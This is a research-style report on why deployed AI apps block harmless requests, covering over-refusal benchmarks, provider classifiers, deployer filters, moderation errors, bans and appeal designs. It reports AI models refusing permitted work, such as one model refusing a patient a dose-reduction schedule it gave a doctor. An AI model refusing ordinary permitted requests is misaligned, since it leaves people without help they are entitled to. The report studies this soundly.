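Over-refusal benchmarks are sets of harmless requests that look like harmful ones. XSTest, an early example, includes a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent eight such sets, 5,914 prompts in all, to six models in August 2026. Two AI judges from other companies read each answer, and Jordan counted a refusal only if both agreed. Jordan separately logged the requests that a provider's classifier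 stopped.

The table gives results for four of the sets and four of the models. Opus 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are Anthropic models.

| Test set | Opus 5, stopped by classifier | Opus 5, refused by model | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused by model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused by model | Haiku 4.5, refused by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| PHTest | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
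| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% |

These models rarely fail XSTest, but they still refuse many of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. None of these percentages measures how often the models refuse ordinary requests, because the test makers chose prompts likely to be refused.

Anthropic's classifier stopped 517 of the 5,914 harmless prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer. Going by Jordan's percentages, the model itself refused about 320 more. Roughly 60% of Opus 5's refusals on these prompts therefore came from a compulsory filter rather than the model's training. The split varies widely between models. In Jordan's full run of 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, OpenAI blocked 146 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the input classifier blocked no requests to Haiku 4.5.

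When a provider's filter stops a request, the app may receive no text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports this for 9.5% of its test prompts with each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, and for none with the open models it tested. The app has to show something in place of the missing answer, so a user could easily blame the app for the provider's decision.

People also complain about blocks in products that providers run themselves, with no deployer in between. University of Chicago researchers read more than a thousand Reddit posts about tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, and many of the users were dealing directly with the provider. Fiction writers described losing violent scenes from historical stories, and some users found that identical requests got different results.

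The choice of model can matter more than anything a deployer adds. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions that differed only in the protein: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Every model received each version five times, with the same two-sentence instruction to act as a helpful biology assistant. For the human proteins, refusals ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two biology apps with identical filters but different models could therefore have refusal rates 90 percentage points apart.

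A provider can also change an app's refusal rate without any action by the deployer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the human-protein requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both models refused every request in the most dangerous group.

Deployers' instructions do affect how often a model refuses. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other wordings on a smaller set of prompts, refusal rates changed by no more than 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models they tested, but by between 27 and 87 points for the other three. A nervous deployer could therefore cause many refusals with a sentence or two, at least with some models.

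It is unclear how many deployers write such sentences. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed sets of instructions from 62 companies and found mostly operational detail, with much less about values or refusals. But leaked instructions aren't a random sample, and they don't show filters that run outside the model.

### Filters that flag the wrong text

A deployer may add a filter because it fears a ban, but the filter's errors determine which harmless requests are blocked. If OpenAI's moderation endpoint always distinguished threats from harmless messages, such as a gardener's complaint about slugs, Drupal's default would block fewer harmless messages even if Drupal's developers feared a ban just as much.

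Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) made the first broad audit of these errors in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. They tested five services, including OpenAI's endpoint, on seven collections of text, and divided the rate of wrongful flags for text about each identity group by the overall rate. If a service wrongly flags 4% of all harmless text and 6% of harmless text about disability, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio was above 1 for seven of the nine groups, with slight variation between services. The exceptions were Christians and straight people. The services tended to wrongly flag writing about disability as self-harm and writing about non-Christian religions as hate.

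Google's Perspective API, one of the five services, is being retired, and many platforms are turning to language models instead. In November 2026, Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*) tested four general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation on reclaimed slurs, which can express pride or contempt depending on who uses them and how. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about how well it performed. Chance and Chang also conclude that adding definitions to a model's instructions can't give it the judgement of context it needs. A storytelling game that replaced its word list with a specialist moderation model might therefore still block a gay character's joke about himself.

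*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited three downloadable moderation models on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68% and 44%. These rates are high partly because they cover only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged.

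Some of the flags may also have been correct. Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but an old list of sexual words flagged 99% of them, so many of these sentences probably came from pornographic pages. But two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91% of those the moderation models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 91% isn't a normal error rate.

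*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives figures closer to what a deployer would need. The researchers asked seven models to check posts from the social network Bluesky for rudeness, intolerance or threats. Among posts that Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers all considered acceptable, the models wrongly flagged between 0% and 9%, depending on the model and the rule. The models made the most mistakes about rudeness. The provider's filter stopped some posts before they reached a model, and the researchers counted those as flagged.

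A deployer's filter could cause most of the refusals of ordinary questions. Jordan's six models refused less than 3% of XSTest, so a filter that wrongly stopped another 3% of similar prompts would at least double the refusals for most of them. If the same filter stopped 3% of FalseReject, it would add little to the 15% to 45% that the models already refuse. But a filter would probably also make more mistakes on FalseReject's harder prompts, so the deployer's share is hard to guess for any particular app.

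Some filtering error is unavoidable under certain policies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that when no algorithm can decide whether an answer breaks a policy, any filter that blocks every forbidden answer must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't establish how often such a filter would block permitted answers in practice, and users might hardly ever ask for the ones it blocks.

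Imprecise classifiers can also lead deployers to filter more because they fear being blocked. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block* (2025), a post on a Microsoft forum, developer Julian Alvarez wrote that Microsoft had blocked all of their app's access to OpenAI's models over suspected violations. Alvarez was confident that the app had broken no rules, but mentioned that medical students uploaded study material with explicit terminology. If a classifier had mistaken that material for a violation and Alvarez had then blocked medical uploads, both the mistake and the fear of another block would have caused the extra filtering. Alvarez didn't report blocking any uploads, and no one has confirmed what triggered Microsoft's block.

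### IatroBench and "defensive AI"

The AI research closest to the studies of defensive medicine compares what models tell patients with what they tell doctors. Gringras (2026), a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios for *IatroBench*. In 54 of them, good advice was likely to conflict with a model's safety training, and in the other six caution was correct. Gringras gave each scenario to six models ten times, producing 3,600 responses. The scenarios included 22 pairs in which a patient and a doctor described much the same case.

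In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and ten days of pills are left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five graded responses, though each time it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist described a similar patient, the model gave a schedule all five times.

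Gringras scored each response for what it left out, on a scale from 0 (it gave the person a workable way forward) to 4 (it refused to engage at all). With Opus 4.6 as the scorer, answers to patients were worse than answers to doctors by an average of 0.38 points across five models. With Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 0.22 (95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.36). Gringras excluded the sixth model, GPT-5.2, because a third of its answers to doctors were blank, probably from reaching the limit on answer length.

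The gap in Opus's answers was 0.65 when Opus scored them but only 0.06 when Gemini did. In Gemini's scores, most of the overall gap came from Meta's Llama 4. The results differed partly because the two models used different scoring rules. Under Gemini's rules, an answer that sent the patient to an emergency department could count as almost complete, while Opus used a checklist of specific advice. Two physicians applied Gemini's rules to 100 responses and mostly agreed with its scores, so the size of the problem depends heavily on whether a referral counts as help.

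The checklist gives better evidence that safety training is involved. On eight of the pairs, the models gave patients 69% of the advice likely to conflict with safety training, and gave doctors 82%. For other advice, the figures were 71% and 73%. If the models had known less about the patients' versions, they should have given patients noticeably less of both kinds of advice.

IatroBench doesn't establish why the models withheld information. The paired questions differed not only in who was asking but also in wording and in at least one clinical detail. The doctor's version also implied that someone would supervise the treatment, which is a good reason to say more. Gringras predicted before the study that models with more safety training would have larger gaps between the two versions, but the correlation across five models was only 0.10. With so few models, the test could hardly have detected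 any but a near-perfect correlation.

In *Defensive AI* (2026), a legal article, Gringras argues that companies train models to say less to avoid lawsuits over bad advice, but that this may expose them to lawsuits over what the models leave out. A chatbot's vague reassurance about worrying symptoms, for example, might stop someone from seeing a doctor. Under US law, a person who starts to help a stranger can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no obligation to help. Gringras adds that a company could hardly call a fuller answer impractical when its model already gives one to doctors.

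The article goes further than the experiment by calling the withholding "deterministic" and built in by design. The current version of *IatroBench* acknowledges that the models' training could not be observed. Fear of lawsuits is one plausible explanation. Another is that people who train models penalise dangerous statements more reliably than unhelpful omissions, which would have the same effect even if nobody had considered lawsuits.

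If fear explains the caution, the provider is the one acting defensively. Gringras tested the models with a single instruction to be a helpful assistant and no filter added by a deployer. A health app built on Opus 4.6 could have seemed overcautious to patients even if its maker had never worried about losing access to the model.

### Lawsuits, brands and children

Deployers may also block content because they fear being sued. In 2025 a US judge treated a chatbot as a product and let claims of defective design proceed against its maker, Character Technologies. Gringras argues that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, almost certainly doesn't cover text that an AI writes. A deployer that blocks conversations about suicide might be worried about a similar lawsuit, the provider's policy or both.

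Timing could help separate these motives. A court ruling applies to every app in the country on the same day, while a provider's warning goes to a single app. If many apps became stricter soon after the ruling, including ones whose providers had sent no warning, the law would be the better explanation.

Companies also add filters to keep a product to one job. *Fence* (2026) describes small models trained to catch off-topic questions in a company's internal financial applications. A finance assistant that declines to explain why bleach and ammonia are dangerous has refused a harmless question, but its narrow purpose can explain the refusal without any provider rule. The user loses little, since another chatbot can answer.

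Refusing too often can also hurt a company's business. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched existing chat logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to come back. Refusals by the other models had no detectable effect. A company worried only about its business might therefore filter less than one worried about a ban.

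Child safety is harder to separate from fear of the provider, because both lead companies to block the same conversations. A toymaker that blocks sexual subjects both protects children and obeys its provider. The other subjects a company blocks may be better evidence of its motive. Skill Struck's filter, for example, can also stop stories about monsters, which suggests concern for children, or crude filtering, more than a careful attempt to avoid a ban.

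### A test that would isolate the deployer's share

Researchers could separate many of these causes by sending the same harmless prompts to an app and directly to its underlying model, using the same model version, settings, access route and instructions. The model's training and the provider's compulsory filters would affect both equally, so any extra refusals by the app would have to come from the deployer's filters or another part of its software.

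This comparison would miss refusals caused by the deployer's instructions, because the bare model would receive them too. Sending the prompts again with neutral instructions instead would reveal those refusals. Together, the two comparisons would measure all the blocking the deployer adds, but they wouldn't explain why it adds it.

To find out why, researchers would repeat the test before and after the provider warned the deployer or tightened a rule. A deployer's concern for its brand or for children would probably change little between tests, so it couldn't easily explain a sudden rise in blocking. But a new version of the model might change how the app and its filters behave, and a news story might frighten every deployer at once, so researchers would also test similar apps whose deployers had received no warning. Frakes and Gruber used the same logic when they compared military patients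 who could sue with those who could not.

The table gives an invented example, in which the provider updates its model between the two tests.

| | Refused by the app | Refused by the bare model | Added by the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned apps, before | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Warned apps, after | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Unwarned apps, before | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Unwarned apps, after | 9% | 6% | 3 points |

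After the warning, the warned deployers add four more points than before, and the unwarned ones add one more. The warning therefore accounts for about three points, or a quarter of the warned apps' refusals. This could be less than the full effect of fear, because fear may already have caused some of the two points that deployers added at the start, and the unwarned deployers may have heard about the warnings.

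The result could also be too high. Providers don't choose whom to warn at random, and a deployer that has just discovered a user asking for nerve-agent instructions might add a filter even if it didn't fear a ban. Comparing apps just above the provider's threshold for a warning with apps just below it would reduce this problem, but only the provider knows which apps those are. A rule change that affected only some products would help too, provided researchers excluded any prompts that the new rule forbade.

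Each prompt would have to be sent several times. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Chat refused the same request in 6 of 20 attempts, even under settings meant to produce consistent answers. Counting refusals also takes care. Jordan found a 33% refusal rate for GPT-5 mini when searching for stock phrases, but the judges found 21%, because the model often began with an apology and then answered. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that general-purpose refusal detectors can miss refusals phrased in a particular app's wording.

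The software around a model can also change its answers, even without a filter. Gringras found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) that safety scores measured directly through an API did not carry over to models running inside larger systems. For example, if the homework app splits a long question into parts before sending it, the model might refuse a part it would have answered in context. To separate the effect of the filters from that of the other software, researchers would need the deployer's help to switch off the filters and leave everything else in place.

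No one appears to have published this test. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* also contains the nearest published comparison, in which models were asked to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One model refused all 15 times through its provider's website, while the same version gave a score through the API. The difference between the app and the bare model is large, but the provider ran both, the comparison used a single disputed prompt, and no warning came between the tests.

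Anyone could run part of the test today without a provider's help, because Drupal publishes its code. They could send a few thousand harmless questions through its OpenAI module with moderation switched on, then again with it switched off. The difference in the share blocked would be the first measured error rate for a filter that its developers say they added to avoid bans.

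## Which enforcement designs reduce overblocking

A provider could make deployers less fearful by punishing fewer of them, but that would also benefit apps that profit from misuse, such as an essay-writing app that makes money from cheating. It could instead keep penalties but change how it applies them, for example by punishing the user rather than the whole app or by correcting enforcement mistakes faster. No provider has published how deployers' filters changed after it altered a penalty, so the evidence for these designs is mostly theory and providers' own documents, plus one laboratory experiment.

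The decision model shows why the form of enforcement could matter. In the earlier chemistry example, a ban cost the homework app $500,000, and each wrongful refusal cost it one cent. One in 100,000 violating answers triggered a ban, as did one in 20 million harmless chemistry answers. The table uses these figures except where a design changes them.

Suppose losing one user costs the app $50, and the provider blocks a user after 1 in 1,000 violating answers and 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. A suspension limited to chemistry costs the app $10,000. If a fast appeal ends a mistaken ban within 15 hours, the ban costs the app about $1,000 in revenue.

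| Invented design | Expected loss per violating answer | Expected loss per harmless chemistry answer | App blocks if the chance of misuse is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the whole account | $5 | 2.5 cents | 0% (all chemistry questions) |
| Block on one user | 5 cents | 0.05 cents | 16% |
| Suspension limited to chemistry | 10 cents | 0.05 cents | 9% |
| Ban on the whole account, with mistakes reversed in 15 hours | $5 | 0.005 cents | 0.2% |

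When the penalty is a ban on the whole account, the app refuses every chemistry question. Blocking single users or suspending a single subject prevents this, but makes the app laxer than the 4.8% cutoff that is best for society in this example. Fast appeals also prevent the blanket refusal, but the app still blocks questions that carry a small risk because the penalty for a real violation is unchanged. With no penalty, the app would block nothing.

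### Blocking one user instead of the whole app

OpenAI lets deployers attach a *safety identifier*, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The deployer creates a stable code for each user by *hashing* their email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a string that doesn't show the original. If someone has not logged in, the deployer can send a code for the session.
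2. The deployer sends the code with every request. Codes don't carry over between APIs, so an app that makes both text and images has to send the code to each.
3. If OpenAI suspects that a user is breaking its policies, it may delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks. The answer appears only if the request passes.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user broke its policies, it blocks the code, and the user's later requests return an error.

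With these codes, the student who spent a week asking about nerve agents could lose access while everyone else kept using the homework app. OpenAI can also send notices about a particular code to the deployer's support staff, who could investigate that student instead of adding a filter for every student.

However, the codes are optional, and OpenAI warns that it can still cut off a whole organisation after repeated violations. It does not say how many blocked users an organisation can have before that happens. Stefr, the developer who checked every message because the limit was secret, would therefore still have a reason to check them.

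A mistaken block is also hard to undo, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code. The app's owner could give an innocent student a new code, but that might go against OpenAI's instruction to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* distinguishes more clearly between the user and the organisation. If a deployer doesn't send user identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access to OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models after suspicious activity. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Deployers can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

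OpenAI says it may limit either the individual user or the whole organisation when it does not retain a customer's data, so these customers have no guarantee that limits will apply only to the individual user.

Penalties aimed at users could weaken deterrence because a blocked user can return with another email address. OpenAI advises deployers to make users log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. These checks make it harder for blocked users to return, but they may also turn away honest students who have no card or don't want to identify themselves.

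A dishonest deployer could also invent a new code for every request, so that no single code built up a record of violations. Providers therefore have good reason to keep the option of banning a whole organisation. Reserving such bans for deployers that falsify codes or ignore notices about particular users would give honest deployers less reason to filter everyone.

It is unclear how many deployers send these codes. Vercel, whose gateway connects apps to AI models, lets customers pass them on to OpenAI, so the option is available beyond OpenAI's own tools. But neither company has published how often deployers use it or whether those who do filter less.

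### Google's change to its Antigravity terms

Providers can also reduce the fear of a ban by limiting what a banned customer loses. On 1 December 2026, after a dispute about a suspended account, Google promised such a limit for Antigravity, its AI coding tool.

On 28 November a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. The account was disabled while he was completing an identity check that Antigravity required. Many developers took this as proof that they could lose their email, photos and files by using the tool.

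Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that one programmer expected to wait months before considering a Google model again. Others suggested opening a separate Google account to try new models. Copes (2026), in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, quotes a developer who put off using Antigravity because a ban from a rival would mean losing only a coding tool.

Google restored the account within a day and said its anti-hijacking systems had made a mistake unrelated to AI use. According to Copes, Noah had activated a gifted trial on an account he had not used for a while, and the combination looked like fraud.

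The old Antigravity terms warned that violations could end a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is another Google coding tool). *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that some developers feared the penalty might go further. Under the new terms, users who commit a violation may lose access to Antigravity and can appeal, but there will be "no impact on your broader Google account".

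Google may therefore have clarified the penalty more than it reduced it. The promise also covers only violations of Antigravity's rules. A mistake by Google's anti-hijacking systems could still lock someone out of everything, although Google is expanding text-message verification so more people can recover their accounts themselves.

This episode is evidence of customer avoidance, not overfiltering. The developers who avoided Antigravity wanted it for their own coding and had no end users whose questions they could block. A deployer with the same fear might choose another provider without changing its filter.

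It will also be hard to tell whether the new promise worked, because Google clarified its rules on the same day by allowing developers to run Antigravity from inside other coding tools. If developers return, they may be responding to that change or to the quick restoration of Noah's account.

In February, Google cut off people who had used their Antigravity logins with OpenClaw, an outside tool that runs AI agents. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users received no warning emails. An Antigravity manager said that only access to that product had ended, but some users said they had lost their entire Google accounts. Google tried to reassure developers by reinstating everyone on 27 February and promising clear steps for restoring accounts in future, but a single screenshot revived the fear nine months later.

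Providers could limit bans on deployers in a similar way. OpenAI's published warning sequence ends with loss of access to GPT-5, and Anthropic's terms let the company suspend part of its service. A provider could also block only chemistry questions from an app with repeated chemistry violations, leaving its history and algebra questions unaffected.

A narrow penalty may deter less when the violation is profitable and a new account is easy to open. In February, Google said that heavy use through outside tools had hurt service for other customers. Someone who saves money that way may accept the risk of losing one tool. Narrow penalties are therefore safer for minor or accidental violations than for an app that knowingly helps people make weapons.

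### Reasons and appeals

A customer who wants to follow the rules may not be able to if the provider doesn't explain what went wrong. In *Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber assumed they had first been suspended for using OpenClaw, which they had removed before the suspension. They acknowledged Google's policy on outside tools in an appeal and regained access in three days. After a second suspension, they concluded that the real cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to reset their usage quota.

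The subscriber's second guess may also be wrong, and Google may have given more information than the post mentions. But a deployer that guesses wrong could block a harmless subject and still be penalized again. Belo, the Argentine company that lost its Claude accounts by mistake, had no better basis for a guess, because Anthropic did not name the rule Belo had supposedly broken.

Explaining every decision in detail would also help people who want to evade the rules. A provider could name the rule and the user involved without revealing the score that triggered the penalty. This would let a deployer correct a specific problem without showing attackers exactly how much they can get away with.

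#### An experiment on wrongful removals

Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested whether appeals can make online platforms less cautious in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands for a two-player game based on takedown notices. One player acted as a platform and the other as a creator whose material someone had complained about.

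The platform had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze had a solution. The correct decision was to take the creator's material down if it did and keep it up otherwise. Half the mazes had solutions. The creator had 30 seconds to study the maze and so could learn more about it than the platform, just as real creators usually know more about their own work than a platform does.

Each player started every round with 10 tokens. The creator lost 4 tokens if the platform took down their material, whether or not the takedown was correct. Each time the platform wrongly kept material up, its chance of losing all its earnings from a five-round set rose by 10 percentage points. Wrongful takedowns did not increase that chance.

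A platform that couldn't solve a maze therefore had a strong reason to take the material down. If it kept the material up, it had a 50% chance of being wrong, which would add a 10% risk of losing up to 50 tokens, for an expected loss of up to 2.5 tokens. If it took the material down, the creator could pay 2 tokens to complain, but the complaint had only a 25% chance of getting through and cost the platform 1 token if it did.

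All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. Then 72 of them played another 15 under the same rules, while the other 76 could also use an outside appeal body. A creator whose complaint had failed could pay 5 tokens to appeal. If the creator won, the body reversed the decision and the creator received 8 tokens. The platform had to cover the creator's fee and the body's charges.

Without the appeal body, players became more cautious with experience. Their error rate rose from 28% in the first half to 42% in the second, and the share of errors that were wrongful takedowns rose from 59% to 72%. The next table compares the two groups in the second half.

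| Result in the last 15 rounds | No appeal body | Appeal body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of all first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of all first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators complained about | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Average platform earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Average creator earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

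The threat of an appeal made platforms less likely to take material down, but not clearly better at judging it. The fall in wrongful takedowns was statistically significant, but the fall in first-decision errors overall, from 42% to 37%, was not. On easy mazes, platforms decided correctly 74% of the time with the appeal body and 61% without it. On hard mazes, the two groups did about equally well.

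Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the appeal body reversing mistakes. Creators appealed in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and 58 of those appeals succeeded. Fiala and Husovec programmed the body never to make an error, so the 75% figure is probably higher than a real body would achieve. They also protected platforms from any further penalty once the body had ruled.

The increase in material wrongly kept up, from 12% to 18%, narrowly missed statistical significance. It still suggests a possible downside of appeals, and Fiala and Husovec warn that harsher penalties for platforms that lose could make them keep up too much material.

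#### Appeals by users and by deployers

The experiment most closely resembles a user's appeal against a deployer. AI Dungeon's players might have used an appeals body like the one in the experiment to challenge mistaken account bans. Such a body would help less with a single refused question, because a student who wants to know about bleach will probably reword the question or search elsewhere rather than pay to appeal. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover cases where the blocked material is worth less than the cost of complaining.

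Letting a deployer appeal a provider's ban reduces the harm from a mistaken ban while keeping the penalty for a real violation. Unlike the other designs in the first table, appeals needn't make the deployer too lax, as long as reviewers can distinguish mistakes from violations. Reviewers who reinstated every company that complained publicly would weaken deterrence.

Speed matters as much as accuracy for a company whose product is offline. Anthropic's published appeal figures don't include how long its reviewers took.

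The experiment also suggests making the losing side in a dispute over a ban pay. At present, a mistaken ban costs a provider such as Anthropic much less than it costs the deployer. If providers had to pay a fee for each ban that an outside body reversed, they would have more reason to check before banning. But they might also hesitate to ban real violators, and the outside body would need to see private messages to judge many cases.

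The European Union's draft Digital Services Act included a similar system for users of online platforms. Fiala and Husovec explain that users who won would have their material restored and their fees reimbursed.

### Approved access for biology and cybersecurity

The designs above change what happens after a suspected violation. Providers can also check who a customer is beforehand and then block fewer of that customer's requests. This makes sense in biology and cybersecurity, where, for example, a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as someone trying to cause an outbreak.

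OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Through the program, approved institutions receive more detailed answers about work that could have both helpful and harmful uses. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and applies its usage policies.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a related programme. An organisation must prove its identity and describe a biology purpose that fits its mission. It must report any suspected misuse of its access within 24 hours. It must also cover certain costs of third-party claims that arise when someone uses that access in violation of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

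Approval may therefore reduce mistaken blocks while increasing what the customer loses if something goes wrong. A research company might answer more of its scientists' questions but restrict which scientists can ask them.

Many people blocked by mistake can't easily get approval. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher complained that OpenAI's tools often refused ordinary tasks such as debugging code and summarising results. The researcher believed that approved access was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get.

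OpenAI also restricts access to its specialised biology models. When it launched models for life-sciences research in April 2026, it offered them to selected business customers with strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for laboratories at US universities, but that plan doesn't include the API access a deployer would need.

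Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply. The middle level is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and the highest is for tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest level in two days and for the middle level in two weeks, though high demand is delaying middle-level decisions.

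By default, approval covers only a company's own security work, which is the main limitation for deployers. A company can apply separately to use Claude on a customer's behalf, or to sell a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. The usual safeguards would therefore still apply to a chatbot sold by a security company, even if the company's own staff had approval.

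Approved users can still be blocked by mistake. In an email to a participant, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting false positives and promised that its staff would review the specific block. These reports could help Anthropic correct its classifier, which might also benefit customers outside the programme.

These programmes could weaken deterrence if an approved employee misuses the access or a criminal steals it. Anthropic requires participants to secure their accounts and generally requires them to let it retain their data. The programmes could also make overblocking worse for everyone else, since a provider that has given large laboratories a way around its filters may feel less pressure to improve them. No published figures show whether this has happened.

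### Safe harbours for deployers

Under a safe harbour, the provider would promise not to ban a deployer for an end user's violation if the deployer had followed published steps. No major provider appears to offer this. OpenAI's rule on cybersecurity identifiers comes closest, because deployers who send the identifiers may lose one user instead of all their users.

OpenAI already recommends many of the steps that a safe harbour could require. These include using identifiers and moderation, attacking one's own app to find weaknesses, limiting prompt length and giving users a way to report problems. But OpenAI does not promise that a deployer who follows all this advice will keep its account.

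*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a legal safe harbour for developers of the most advanced models. Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that volunteered and met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from civil lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. Because several organisations could offer certification, Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient.

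Ball's proposal would not protect a deployer from losing its contract with a provider, but it might help indirectly. A provider that worried less about being sued over its customers' misuse could be more patient with deployers, which would reverse the cascade that Kreimer described.

A safe harbour in the contract between provider and deployer would act more directly by specifying how much monitoring is enough. Hamdani's analysis suggests that a host that knows this has less reason to overfilter. Stefr, for instance, might have stopped checking trusted users if OpenAI had promised that checking new ones was sufficient.

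The danger is that deployers would do only what the list requires. In the decision model, a deployer with complete protection expects no loss from answering a violating request, so it blocks only what the list requires it to block. FoloToy could have installed a moderation filter and limited prompt length without discovering that its bear became less safe over a long conversation.

A badly chosen list could also cause overblocking. The safe harbour in US copyright law, for example, is one reason hosts comply with weak complaints. If an AI provider made its safe harbour depend on blocking everything that the moderation endpoint flagged, deployers would have to block even the war films and ghost stories it flagged to stay protected.

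A better list would require deployers to test for both kinds of error. The homework app might have to send its chatbot dangerous requests, some spread over long conversations, and harmless questions about subjects such as bleach. To keep its protection, the app would have to stop nearly all the dangerous requests and refuse no more than a small share of the harmless ones. The provider would need to change the questions regularly, or deployers could tune their filters to pass the test. The provider could also withdraw protection from a deployer that knew about a serious problem and ignored it, even if the deployer had completed every step on the list.
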